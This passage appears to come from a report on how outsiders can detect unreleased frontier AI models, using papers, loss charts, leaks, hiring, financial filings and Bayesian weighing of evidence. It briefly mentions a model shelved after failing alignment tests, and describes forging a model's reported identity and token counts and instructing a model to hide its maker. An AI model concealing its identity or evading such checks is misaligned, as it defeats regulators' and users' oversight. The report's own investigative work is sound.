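| Rare facts (Li) | 3.2 times either way, for total size only | No |
| Famous texts (Nikolić) | Within 2 times for dense models; for mixtures of experts, true size was 1.2 to 9 times the lower bound | No |
| Probabilities and timing (Ellis and colleagues) | 53% to 65% on average, for size only, in models of up to 30 billion parameters | No |
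| Benchmark scores | Probably 10 times or more | No, but they can support designation on capability |

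## Reading papers, published results and leaks for traces of unreleased models

An investigator can't query a model that only its developer's staff can use, or find it in any catalogue. But the people who build and use such models publish results, which sometimes reveal that the models exist. In early November 2026, an outside assessment of Anthropic's research and a mathematical proof, published a day apart, revealed unreleased models from the company.

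Before treating a trace like this as a discovery, the investigator has to rule out models that are already public. This takes a list of every model the developer has released, with its launch date, retirement date and other names. Saved catalogues supply much of it. The list has to match the date of the work, because a paper may appear months later. For example, a November paper may describe August experiments on an unreleased model that the developer then launched in October. A model missing from the list may still be a version of a public one, perhaps with its safety filters removed.

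### Unnamed models in a results table

The assessment was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, had unusual access to Anthropic's internal data. 新智元's *Anthropic最强Model 4首次曝光！RSI狂飙2倍速* (2026), an excitedly written Chinese news report, picked out four unreleased models from METR's appendix. Anthropic finished training "Unreleased 2022" in 2022, Model 2 in July 2026, Model 3 in August or September 2026, and Model 4 in September or October 2026.

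METR had labelled these models as unreleased. If a row in a table had no such label, the investigator would compare its scores with those of public models on the same tests and at the same settings. A mismatch is weak evidence of a new model, since the same model can score differently when it has more time to reason.

Scores can show roughly how far an unreleased model is ahead of a public one. Model 4 scored 178.6 on AECI, Anthropic's index of results across many benchmarks, while the public model Opus 5.5 scored 174.5. According to 新智元, Anthropic's models had recently been gaining about 29 points a year, so a 4.1-point lead equals about seven weeks of progress. Leaving out three benchmarks with faulty or overly hard questions raises Model 4's score by 1.1 points, or another two weeks.

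Outsiders soon tried to identify these models. In *dprkay's Shortform*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, dprkay (2026) noticed that Model 2 and an early version of Model 3 had the same dates as public models, and took them to be different checkpoints of the same pretrained models. dprkay also assumes that Model 4 belongs to Anthropic's Mythos line, because of its high score and the timing of earlier releases. Model 3's identity is less clear. 新智元 passes on a guess that it is an unreleased Mythos 5.5, while dprkay seems to group it with the smaller Opus models.

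These guesses affect whether a registration duty would cover each model. If dprkay is right about Model 2, the European Commission would probably count it as part of the public model, and it may not have needed its own notification. If Model 4 came from a new training run, passed 10^25 FLOP and didn't fall under the exclusion for research models, it might have needed one.

The high score doesn't show how much compute Model 4 needed. According to a passage that dprkay quotes, METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused Anthropic's recent acceleration. An investigator who assumed that Model 4 had needed far more compute than its predecessors would contradict the best-informed outside assessment.

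Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold details that could help other developers. METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. Outsiders know that important evidence is missing, but they can't check the model list against it or tell whether the list is complete.

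### A credit in a mathematical proof

The day after METR published its assessment, the start-up Physical Superintelligence (PSI) announced a proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, which had been open since 2008. The theorem establishes that, for most long strings of random bits, a quantum computer can't answer a yes-or-no question about the string with exponentially fewer reads of the data than an ordinary computer needs. PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) credits a research system "running a non-public Anthropic model". The system had a complete proof on the third day of its run, and the proof checker Lean accepted it.

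The credit shows that Anthropic had a model that at least one outside company could use but the public couldn't. If Anthropic was giving selected customers early access, other people may know about the model too, and an investigator could look for similar credits in their work.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, one of the two people who posed the conjecture, writes in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (2026) that PSI had told him about the proof several weeks earlier and that he kept it secret until the announcement. The model must therefore have existed at least several weeks before 6 November. It could be much older, since PSI gave no date for the run.

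PSI did not name the model, and Anthropic did not respond to Business Insider's request for comment, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic未发布模型参与研究，实验室称3天证明量子计算重要猜想* (2026). The credit also omits the model's size and training compute, the terms of PSI's access, and whether Anthropic planned to release the model. *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (Swayne, 2026) repeats the credit from PSI's post, so it isn't an independent source.

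There isn't enough evidence to say which model PSI used, or whether it is on METR's list. The dates would allow Model 2 or Model 3 from that list, and perhaps Model 4. But 新智元 reports that nobody outside Anthropic had yet been able to test Model 4, which would rule it out if the report is correct and the same was true when PSI ran its system. PSI might equally have used a preview of a model that Anthropic has since launched, or one that METR never listed.

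### A result that no public model can reproduce

Sometimes a paper has no such credit but reports a result that seems beyond every public model. An investigator can test this by giving public models the same problem, with the same tools and as much computing time as the paper reports.

A public model's failure to solve the problem is hard to interpret. If the model has a probability p of solving it in one run, it fails n runs in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. A model that succeeds 14% of the time still has a one-in-twenty chance of failing 20 times in a row. If each run takes three days, as PSI's did, even 20 attempts could be expensive. The investigator also has to use models trained before the result came out and keep them off the internet, because otherwise the models could repeat the published solution.

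An outsider who saw only the proof could also have mistaken a better research system for a better model. Aaronson doesn't know how much of the work to credit to Anthropic's model and how much to PSI's system, which directed it. A public model might have found the proof in an equally good system, though it would probably fail in an ordinary chat window.

If a public model reproduces the result, the achievement no longer suggests a hidden model. PSI's credit would still be good evidence, because it rests on the company's own statement and not on the difficulty of the problem.

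### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

Developers also reveal unreleased models when they chart their progress. OpenAI's chief scientist published *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) on 22 November 2026. It records how well the company's models predict text after pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training. Pachocki wanted developers to use this measure in shared safety standards, and he acknowledged that publishing the record would give competitors a clearer view of OpenAI's position.

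The measure is called pretraining loss or log-perplexity. The developer gives the model a text it has not seen before and records the probability p that it assigned to each correct token. For a text of N tokens, the loss is

L = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N).

A lower loss means better predictions. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. For a loss L, the geometric mean of the probabilities a model assigns to the correct tokens is e^(−L), so these losses correspond to about 37%, 40% and 47%.

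Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the data for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The data cover 13 models, which OpenAI tested on a fixed set of text from its own codebase. Cotra and colleagues fitted two straight lines and found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then, 7.1 times as fast.

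The last model on the chart is labelled only as internal. An investigator would find it by checking each point against the list of released models. Cotra and colleagues left the model out of their fit and plotted it with a hollow marker. Zvi Mowshowitz's post *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, notes a further gap between GPT-6.2 and this model.

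The size of such a gap is a poor guide to how far ahead a model is, because an improvement of 0.01 takes a little over three weeks at the recent rate but more than five months at the earlier one. The internal model's position on the time axis doesn't show its age either. OpenAI plotted the models by release or evaluation date, so the point for an unreleased model marks when someone tested it, which could be well after training ended.

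OpenAI did not publish the training compute, which a regulator would want. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) welcomes the chart but calls for the same data plotted against training FLOP. Loss can't stand in for compute, because better training methods can lower loss without more compute. A METR employee quoted in *Don't Worry About the Vase* thinks such efficiency gains are a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research.

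Pretraining loss also doesn't reflect reinforcement learning or other later training. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later reasoning model o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. A developer could therefore use much more compute to build a much stronger model on an old base without moving the pretraining loss curve.

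The acceleration may have been less sharp than it looks. The test text was small, and Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, is concerned that the curve's shape is an artefact of the measurement. *Don't Worry About the Vase* doubts this but says the chart may not correct for OpenAI's change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Broader capability indexes show no matching break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR researchers' hypothesis for this mismatch, which is that models differ in how well they use additional output.

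If the acceleration is real, it may have a more ordinary explanation than a secret project, as gw (2026) suggests in *gw's Shortform*. OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, then described a model codenamed Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming together. If OpenAI had solved its pretraining problems and had spare computing capacity, one would expect a run of quick improvements.

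gw also uses the chart's labels to guess which model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. The candidates are GPT-6.2 Astra and an internal model with the same pretraining. OpenAI published the solution on 8 September, and GPT-6.2 Astra appeared on OpenRouter on 18 November, according to a headline on overfeed.news. If gw is right, the pretrained model existed at least ten weeks before customers could use anything built on it.

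### When researchers stop publishing

Missing publications can be a clue. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov searched foreign journals for responses to his work on nuclear fission and found that papers on the subject had disappeared and that many leading fission researchers had stopped publishing altogether. He concluded, correctly, that the Americans were secretly working on a bomb, and he wrote to Stalin. Soviet spies in Britain had already reported on bomb research there, so his letter wasn't the Soviets' only evidence.

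It worked because physicists had published freely on fission until shortly before. An investigator can calculate how likely a similar gap is to occur by chance. If a team's papers appear independently at an average rate of r a year, the chance of seeing none for t years is e^(−rt). A given six-month period would have no papers 0.25% of the time for a team that averages 12 a year, but 37% of the time for a team that averages two.

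This calculation only shows whether the silence is unusual. The investigator must also estimate how much more likely the silence is if the developer has a hidden model than if it doesn't. Suppose 90% of researchers working on a secret bomb would stop publishing, but only 5% of those doing other work would. A researcher's silence would then be 18 times as likely if they were working on the bomb. But if 95% of AI developers with a hidden model withhold their training details, and 90% of those without one do too, the ratio is only 1.06, and the silence is almost no evidence of a hidden model.

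The figures are invented, but the second pair is closer to how leading AI companies behave. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), writes that labs rarely share data like OpenAI's loss record. Pachocki's hesitation and Anthropic's redactions both suggest that competition is reason enough to withhold information.

Anthropic's loss curve is a small test of the idea. When OpenAI published its record, Anthropic had not published a comparable one, and Don't Worry About the Vase called on it to do so. Kaplan published Anthropic's curve on 4 December, 12 days after OpenAI's. Anyone who had accused Anthropic of hiding its progress because of the gap would then have had to withdraw the accusation.

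Aaronson was surprised that his conjecture wasn't among the large batch of open problems that OpenAI had released solutions to a few weeks before PSI's announcement. He assumed that OpenAI had tried it and wondered whether it was much harder than the others. That is a more natural explanation than OpenAI hiding a proof, and it shows why investigators need to consider competing explanations before treating an absence as evidence for any of them.

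Redactions are more useful than missing papers because they show where information was withheld. According to 新智元, Anthropic blacked out a table in METR's assessment that forecast its models' scores over the coming months. An outsider can infer that the forecast exists and roughly what it covers, but not how many unreleased models it included. An unexplained change by one team may also be worth following up, such as when it stops updating a benchmark series just as its members move to an unnamed project.

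### Leaks, press reports and model names in software

The documents discussed so far were all published deliberately. Leaks can reveal what a developer meant to keep secret, but they need different checks. The investigator should separate what a leaked document contains from what a reporter heard, and find out whether the developer has confirmed either.

In March 2026 Fortune reported that a misconfigured website had exposed Claude Mythos, which Anthropic had not yet announced. Leaked material placed the model in a new tier called Capybara, larger and more capable than Opus. The description was a good reason to ask about training compute, but "larger than Opus" can't be compared with 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP. Anthropic gave selected organisations a preview in April, so the leak gave outsiders only a few weeks' notice.

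The model might have stayed unknown for longer if Anthropic had cancelled it, as OpenAI did with the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters reported that decision in September, citing the Wall Street Journal, and OpenAI's safety chief said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The two news reports count as one source, but the company's statement makes it fairly certain that GPT-6.1 Astra existed. Without the reports and the statement, the main public clue would have been the jump from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra in OpenAI's version numbers. Companies skip numbers for many reasons, so a gap like this is only a reason to look further.

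The EU's duty to notify can begin before training does, but it doesn't cover models that stay in research and development. If OpenAI never put its shelved model, GPT-6.1 Astra, on the European market, proving that the model exists wouldn't prove that OpenAI had to file a notification.

Software can also reveal an unreleased model. An API's reply often includes the model's name, and an app may contain a list of the models it can call. Developers sometimes add a new name to these places before launch, or forget to remove the name of a model they have adapted. The investigator should save the complete reply with its date, repeat the request from another account and compare the name with the list of released models. A name in an app's settings may be a placeholder for a model that doesn't exist yet. A name in an API reply is better evidence, but the service's operator can set it to anything,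 so the investigator should also check token counts or compare the model's answers with a known profile.

This method could be especially useful for models sold under another brand. In March 2026 users reportedly discovered that Composer 2, a model from the coding company Cursor, was built on a Kimi model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. If so, the base model was already known and only its connection with Composer 2 was hidden. An EU regulator would then need to know whether Cursor's additional training used more than a third of the original training compute, which would make Cursor count as a provider itself.

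### How long the models had existed

For most of these models, outsiders can establish only a minimum age at the time of discovery.

| Model | Evidence of its age | Age when outsiders learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's "Unreleased 2022" | Trained in 2022; METR's list appeared in November 2026 | About four years, unless Anthropic had mentioned it before |
| Anthropic's Model 2 | Training finished in July 2026 | Three to four months |
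| Anthropic's Model 3 | Training finished in August or September | Five weeks to three months |
| Anthropic's Model 4 | Training finished in September or October | Up to two months |
| PSI's Anthropic model | Aaronson heard of the proof several weeks before the announcement | At least several weeks |
| OpenAI's internal model | OpenAI had tested it by 22 November | Unknown |
| Claude Mythos | Exposed in March, before its April preview | Unknown |
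| GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI had tested it by late September | Unknown |

Composer 2 isn't in the table because the reported discovery concerned its origin and not its existence.

The table makes discovery look quicker than it probably is, because recent models can appear in it only if they became known quickly. Suppose a developer trains ten models early in a year, and outsiders learn of five after two months and the other five after three years. At the end of that year, an investigator would know of only the first five and would conclude that outsiders usually learn of a model within two months. "Unreleased 2022" is the only entry old enough to have stayed unknown for years, and outsiders learned of it from an assessment that Anthropic had agreed to.

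The choice of companies adds to the bias. Anthropic and OpenAI are among the most closely watched AI developers, and journalists have good reason to pursue every rumour about them. Both also sell their models, so launch material for Mythos already existed when the website exposed the model. A company that meant to keep a model for its own use would have no launch page to leak and no customers to credit the model in a paper.

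These cases can't show what share of hidden models outsiders find, because nobody can count the models that never leaked. Protected whistleblowing may reveal some of those, but only if an employee decides to come forward. All eight cases also involve developers that outsiders already knew about. For a company that publishes and sells nothing, an investigator would have to look for activities that are hard to hide, such as recruiting researchers and raising money.

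## Reading hiring and funding for signs of a hidden model

Job adverts, company accounts and investors' announcements can point to an organisation able to train a frontier model, even if it has released nothing. They seldom point to a particular model, because adverts rarely name the model a new engineer will work on and accounts don't list training runs.

### What job adverts reveal

*What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* (Denain and Hutcheson, 2026), an analysis for Epoch AI, calculates the share of open roles in each type of work at OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google DeepMind and other leading developers. It uses roles listed on the companies' careers pages in early March 2026.

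Sales and related jobs made up 31% of Anthropic's open roles and 28% of OpenAI's, up from 17% and 18% a year earlier. Research made up 12% at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI. Both companies train frontier models, so a company can be training one even when research is a small share of its open roles.

The adverts revealed more about new projects. OpenAI had 21 open roles for designing its own chips, about 3% of all its open roles, and 15 for a consumer device. One advert described imaging systems for a battery-powered portable product, and another involved running AI models on the device. Denain and Hutcheson inferred that OpenAI was planning a portable device with a camera and its own AI chip.

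Anthropic advertised no chip roles, but it sought people to oversee data centres that outside firms would design and build, and it advertised three legal roles for negotiating data-centre contracts. Its stock-market prospectus later described work of this kind. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that, around 30 September, the company began signing leases for data centres that partners will run for it. The adverts had pointed to this activity about six months earlier, though not to any model that Anthropic would train there.

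Denain and Hutcheson could not tell from job adverts how many people already worked on a project. Twenty vacancies might belong to a large, growing team or to one that doesn't exist yet, and a single advert might lead to ten hires or none. They also found it hard to distinguish work on a new product from improvements to an old one.

Some vacancies are closer to large-scale training than others, but all of them have ordinary explanations.

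| Role | Why it might suggest large-scale training | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining researcher | The company is building a model from scratch | The model is small, or specialised in something like speech or biology |
| Engineer for clusters of thousands of chips | A long training run needs someone to keep the chips working together | The company rents out computing, or needs the chips to answer users |
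| Specialist in making AI code run faster | A small gain in speed saves millions of dollars on a large run | The company wants to serve an existing model more cheaply |
| Web-crawling or data-licensing staff | A new model needs trillions of tokens of text | The company runs a search engine or sells data |
| Designer of reinforcement-learning environments | The company is training a model to carry out long tasks | It is adapting another developer's model, or sells environments to other developers |
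| Data-centre designer or contract lawyer | The company is securing computing capacity of its own | It needs the capacity for customers |
| Chip designer | The company expects to need computing for years | The chip is for a phone or another device |

Several of these roles at one company within a few months are better evidence than one alone, unless the company is a cloud provider that would hire for most of them anyway. An investigator should save dated copies of careers pages, because companies take adverts down once they fill the job.

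*AML for AI as a verification mechanism*, a proposal modelled on anti-money-laundering checks, suggests collecting job listings from the recruitment platforms Greenhouse and Lever and combining them with company registers, public tenders and shipping records to look for hidden training runs. The author calls the idea "very raw" and took the list of sources from a chatbot, so it can't be treated as a tested method.

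A lack of job adverts is weak evidence that no covert project exists. A covert project can recruit through personal contacts, and a team inside a large company can borrow staff. For example, Denain and Hutcheson learned little from job adverts about how Google DeepMind sells its models, because Google's existing sales organisation handles those sales.

Headcount isn't a good measure of computing either. MiniMax, a Chinese developer with customers around the world, had only 568 full-time employees at the end of June 2026, according to its *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026).

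### Watching safety testers online

OpenAI gives its red team, who test a new model's safety and robustness, access to the model a few weeks before launch. Reworr, a researcher at Palisade Research, wondered whether testers post less on social media while they are busy. Reworr took about 30 testers' names from OpenAI's system cards, the safety documents published with its models, and compared their Twitter activity with the dates of past launches.

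Twitter activity dipped slightly before launches, but the signal was too weak to be reliable. Reworr attributed this mainly to the small number of accounts and Twitter's restrictions on collecting data, and suggested combining several weak signals, such as code contributions and changes in hiring.

A larger sample might help, but false alarms would remain a problem. Suppose a company launches four models a year, and testers go noticeably quiet before half of the launches and also in one ordinary week out of ten. Over a year, an investigator would see two correct warnings and about five false ones.

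Even a reliable version would mostly predict launches, because a company that keeps a model to itself may not use outside testers and won't publish a system card naming them.

### What companies have to disclose about money

A company that lists its shares has to publish a prospectus with its accounts, important contracts and main risks. The company can be held legally liable for misleading investors, so the figures in a prospectus are more trustworthy than most press estimates. But prospectuses don't normally list training runs, since investors don't need that information.

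Zhipu and MiniMax disclosed their research computing costs when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) cites those documents for figures of $216 million for Zhipu in the year to June 2025 and $141 million for MiniMax in the year to September 2025. Another Epoch AI page gives $142 million for MiniMax in the first nine months of 2025. Those nine months fall within the year to September, so their cost can't exceed the full year's, and the two pages must differ in their dates or definitions. An investigator should check the prospectus before relying on either.

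Listed companies have to report their finances regularly. MiniMax spent $296.9 million on research and development in the first half of 2026, more than twice as much as a year earlier. It attributed the increase mainly to cloud services for training but didn't break the total down by model.

Zhipu's plans for new money are just as general. Caixin Global (2025) reported that Zhipu had earmarked about 70% of the proceeds of its Hong Kong listing for developing general-purpose models between 2026 and 2028. By June the company was seeking another 15 billion yuan ($2.2 billion) from a Shanghai listing, again mainly for model development, according to Caixin Global (2026). Money for model development can pay for salaries and experiments as well as training runs.

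Disclosures about dealings with large shareholders can be more revealing. Alibaba owns about 11% of MiniMax, so Hong Kong's listing rules treat Alibaba's cloud business as a connected party, and MiniMax has to publish a yearly cap on its spending there. MiniMax's *Revision of Annual Caps for Continuing Connected Transactions* (2026), dated 26 August, raised the 2026 cap from $115 million to $300 million. The company had spent $75.6 million with Alibaba Cloud in the first half of the year. It gave growing demand for model training as one reason for the increase, along with serving users and improving security. A cap is only a maximum, and MiniMax doesn't have to publish one for cloud companies that aren't connected to it.

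A supplier's filing can also reveal a customer's contracts. Anthropic announced on 1 June 2026 that it had confidentially submitted a draft prospectus to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), but the public couldn't read it until 26 October. In the meantime, Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* compiled what was already known, including a reported computing contract worth $1.25 billion a month that a SpaceX filing had revealed.

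Private companies disclose much less. In the United States, a company that raises money privately often has to send the SEC a short notice, Form D, within 15 days of the first sale. The notice names the company's directors and executives and gives the amount raised, but it doesn't cover computing. Most private American companies don't publish accounts either. OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025 became public only through a leak, according to *Anthropic, Adding It Up* by capefearadvisors. They showed costs of $34 billion, close to half of it paid to Microsoft.

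Announcements by investors are voluntary, so the parties can leave out whatever they like, including the amount.

### Converting money into compute

Denain and Wu assumed in March 2026 that renting a high-end AI chip cost between $1.50 and $3 an hour. At $2 an hour, the 6.9 million chip-hours needed for a run of 10^25 FLOP cost about $14 million, and a run of 10^26 FLOP about $140 million.

These figures assume the chips average 40% of their peak speed. Denain and Wu assumed only 15% to 35% for initial training on the H800, a chip with the H100's peak speed but slower memory and connections. With their range of prices, a 10^25 run would cost $12 million to $56 million.

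The table compares the $2 estimates with what four developers spend. The OpenAI figures are Epoch AI's estimate of what OpenAI spent on research computing in 2024 and the amount OpenAI has committed to spend on all computing in 2026.

| Developer and period | Computing costs | Share needed for 10^25 FLOP | Share needed for 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax, year to September 2025, research only | $141 million | 10% | 99% |
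| Zhipu, year to June 2025, research only | $216 million | 6% | 65% |
| OpenAI, 2024, research only | $5 billion | 0.3% | 2.8% |
| Anthropic, second quarter of 2026, all computing | $5.6 billion | 0.25% | 2.5% |
| OpenAI, 2026, all computing | $50 billion | 0.03% | 0.3% |

At Anthropic's second-quarter rate, $14 million pays for about five and a half hours of computing. Rounding could put the $5.6 billion figure off by up to $50 million in either direction, more than the cost of three $14 million runs. Even a 10^26 run would cost only what the company spends on computing in a little over two days.

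Financial accounts are more useful for ruling out a large run at a small company. A 10^26 FLOP run would have used almost all of MiniMax's research computing budget for the year. The company rents all its research computing, so it had no chips of its own on which to hide another run.

To work backwards from a budget to a model, an investigator can use

C = 3600 × S × f × H × U / p,

where C is the training compute in FLOP, S is the amount spent on computing, f is the share that went into the final training run, H is the chip's peak speed in operations per second, U is the share of that speed it achieved, and p is the price of a chip-hour.

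Of these, f is usually the hardest to estimate. Denain and Wu compared the companies' research computing costs with the estimated cost of training the models they released. Final training runs accounted for 9.6% of research computing costs at OpenAI, 12.3% at Zhipu and 22.6% at MiniMax. The rest went on experiments, training data generation, unreleased models and other research. Each percentage covers all of a company's released models, so the share for any one model is smaller.

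The resulting range can be wide. MiniMax's new cap lets it spend up to $224 million with Alibaba Cloud in the second half of 2026. If between 9.6% and 22.6% of that went into a single final run, the run would cost $22 million to $51 million. With Denain and Wu's ranges for price and chip use, this would buy about 4 × 10^24 to 4 × 10^25 FLOP. The EU's threshold falls in the middle of that range. The estimate is also on the high side, because MiniMax may not reach the cap and will spend some of the money on serving users.

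The financial share doesn't match the legal definition of training compute either. The EU's threshold excludes failed experiments, which still cost money, but includes the compute used to generate private training data, which Denain and Wu place outside the final run. The legal total could therefore be higher than an estimate based on f.

Chips that a company already owns cause a different error, because they don't appear in its rental bills. Zhipu owns some of its equipment, but its prospectus doesn't list the cost of that equipment separately, so the $216 million is incomplete. An investigator who looked only at purchases would miss most of Anthropic's computing. Its capital spending was just $482 million in the first half of 2026 because it rented nearly all its computing (Tully, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*). SpaceX has large data centres but rents some of the capacity to Anthropic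 and Google, so its purchases overstate what it can use for its own models.

Promises of future spending are even harder to interpret. Forlini puts Anthropic's commitments at $542 billion to $567 billion, Tully at $630 billion, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, at roughly $800 billion. All three used the same prospectus but presumably counted different contracts. Some of the contracts last for 20 years, so the totals provide almost no evidence about a model that Anthropic might be training now.

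### Safe Superintelligence

Safe Superintelligence (SSI) is a good test of these methods because it has raised a lot of money without releasing a model. Ilya Sutskever founded it in June 2024 with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. Over the next two years it published no research, and its website had little beyond a mission statement and a way to apply for jobs, according to 机器之心's *Ilya新模型要来了* (2026). In 2025 it raised $2 billion at a valuation of $32 billion.

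On 27 July 2026, SSI announced a "substantial" investment from Nvidia. Neither company disclosed the amount (Dina, 2026, *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*), but *英伟达给 GPT 之父Ilya Sutskever花了50亿美元* (余, 2026) reported that it was $5 billion. A month later, *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (Globes, 2026) put the total SSI had raised at $7 billion. At $2 per chip-hour, 2% of that would pay for a 10^26 FLOP training run.

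The money shows that SSI could train a model above either threshold, but not that it has. The company said the investment would let it increase its compute tenfold within 12 months, and added, "We reached the point where our research is worth scaling." This suggests that its largest runs were still to come. But SSI didn't disclose how much compute it already had, and 10,000 H100s would have been enough to reach 10^25 FLOP in about a month.

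Sutskever's approach makes SSI's spending even harder to interpret. He believes that adding data and compute to current models brings diminishing returns, and 余 reports that SSI is looking for a different technical route. SSI might build a very capable model with relatively little compute, or spend years on small experiments. It has also relied mainly on Google's chips, so Nvidia's chip prices and speeds give only a rough estimate of how much compute its money buys.

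Hiring would be little help in finding a hidden model at a company like this. Levy wrote after the Nvidia deal that deep learning happens when a small team "operates a big computer".

Investors seemed to offer better clues in August. Gavin Baker, founder of the investment firm Atreides Management, said on a podcast that SSI planned to release its first model that month. On 25 August, Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm a16z, wrote that he had just gained access to what would be the year's most important model release. He didn't name the developer, but observers suspected SSI because a16z had invested in it.

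No launch appears to have followed by early December. Casado may have been testing another company's model, or SSI may have changed its plans. Investors also have a financial interest in promoting companies they own. Their hints are some evidence that SSI had a working model in August, but they give no basis for estimating its training compute.

The America First Policy Institute claims that the US government has no visibility into SSI, based on the company never having released a model. The lack of a release does not rule out a confidential briefing. Some outsiders know more than the public, since Nvidia had what 余 describes as rare access to SSI's secret research.

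SSI is the best-known candidate for a hidden frontier model, but even if it has trained one with more than 10^26 FLOP, it probably hasn't missed a filing. It has no revenue, so it won't have to file a disclosure statement in New York, and a model kept for research requires neither a transparency report in California nor a notification in the EU.

### Choosing whom to ask

Access to enough chips for a 10^25 FLOP training run is too common to single out a suspect. At the end of 2025, the world's AI compute was equivalent to about 20 million H100s, or 2,000 clusters of 10,000. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used only 10% to 15% of the world total at that time. Satellite images and power records may help locate large clusters, but they don't show what the chips are doing.

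Hiring and funding are more useful for deciding whom to question than for proving a violation. MiniMax's filings give good reason to ask how much compute its newest models required, especially as 60.8% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from outside mainland China, but they are not evidence that it failed to notify the European Commission. Alibaba Cloud should know how many chips MiniMax rented from it and for how long, though it may not know which training run used them.

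Nvidia and Google are the obvious outsiders to ask about SSI because they have supplied or agreed to supply its computing. They may owe the company confidentiality, so a journalist would probably learn less from them than a regulator with legal powers would. Job adverts can point to other people to approach. For example, a vacancy for someone to manage data-centre contractors shows that the company uses contractors, who may know when a large cluster began operating.

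OpenAI and Anthropic can clearly afford another frontier model, so an investigator would do better to ask about a specific unreleased model, such as Model 4 in METR's assessment, than to search the companies' accounts for the cost of training it.

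## Combining the evidence and taking it to a regulator

Most public signals of a hidden model are weak by themselves. A company may be hiring pretraining researchers, renting more chips and attracting rumours, but each of these has an innocent explanation. How much suspicion they justify together depends partly on how many developers hide models, which the signals can't show.

### A worked example

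All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose 50 developers could train a frontier model, and two of them are hiding one that they are required to register. An investigator screens all 50 using hiring data, funding data and press rumours. The screen catches 80% of the developers hiding a model and wrongly flags 5% of the rest.

On average, the screen flags 1.6 of the two hiders and 2.4 of the other 48 developers, so only 40% of flags (1.6 out of 4) are correct. The share is this low, even though the screen wrongly flags only 5% of innocent developers, because they outnumber hiders 24 to 1.

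Odds make it easier to add more evidence:

odds after the evidence = odds before it × likelihood ratio.

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the developer is hiding a model than if it isn't. For a flag, this is 0.80/0.05, or 16. The odds before the screen are 2 to 48, or 1/24. Multiplying the two gives odds of 2 to 3, which is the same 40%.

Now suppose a scientific paper credits an unnamed model from one of the flagged companies, and such a credit is five times as likely if the company is a hider. The odds rise to 10 to 3, or a probability of 77%. If the investigator instead finds a second newspaper repeating a rumour already counted in the screen, the probability stays at 40%, because the newspaper would have repeated the rumour whether or not it was true. An investigator who mistook that article for an independent signal as strong as the paper's credit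 would reach 77%, and would reach 94% after making the same mistake with a third newspaper.

Two signals can also overlap when neither is a copy of the other. A fast-growing company recruits more people and collaborates on more papers whether or not it is hiding a model, so the credit may be weaker evidence if the screen flagged the company for its hiring. If, among flagged companies, those hiding a model are only twice as likely to have the credit as those that aren't, the probability rises to 57%.

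In a real case, an investigator would have to guess the base rate, and should give results for several. If one of the 50 developers were hiding a model, a flagged developer would have a 25% chance of being the one. If five were, the chance that a flagged developer was hiding a model would be 64%. Few likelihood ratios have been measured, either. The controlled trial by Zhang and colleagues implies a ratio of about 32 for a failed fingerprint check (95% of substituted models failed, against 3% of genuine ones), but the trial was easier than a real search. Nobody seems to have measured a ratio for job adverts or funding rounds.

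### Recording a finding

Before weighing the evidence, the investigator should list every plausible explanation and ask how well each signal fits each one. The people who took Hunter Alpha for a DeepSeek model skipped this step. For an anonymous model, the list might include a new model from the suspected developer, an old one with new settings, a rival's model, and another company's adaptation of published weights.

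Each signal also needs a note of its source, so that the investigator counts signals from the same source only once. This applies to measurements as well as rumours. For example, a model's context window and maximum answer length count as one signal because the same operator supplied both.

Xi tested what happens when an operator forges one kind of evidence. He labelled a service as GLM-5.3, ran a Kimi model from the rival developer Moonshot behind it, and altered the reported token counts to match GLM's. The service passed the token test. But he had not altered the model's answers, so when he asked about its identity, it named Kimi and Moonshot, contradicting that result. A more careful forger would also have instructed the model not to name its maker, as Zhipu did with Ox Alpha.

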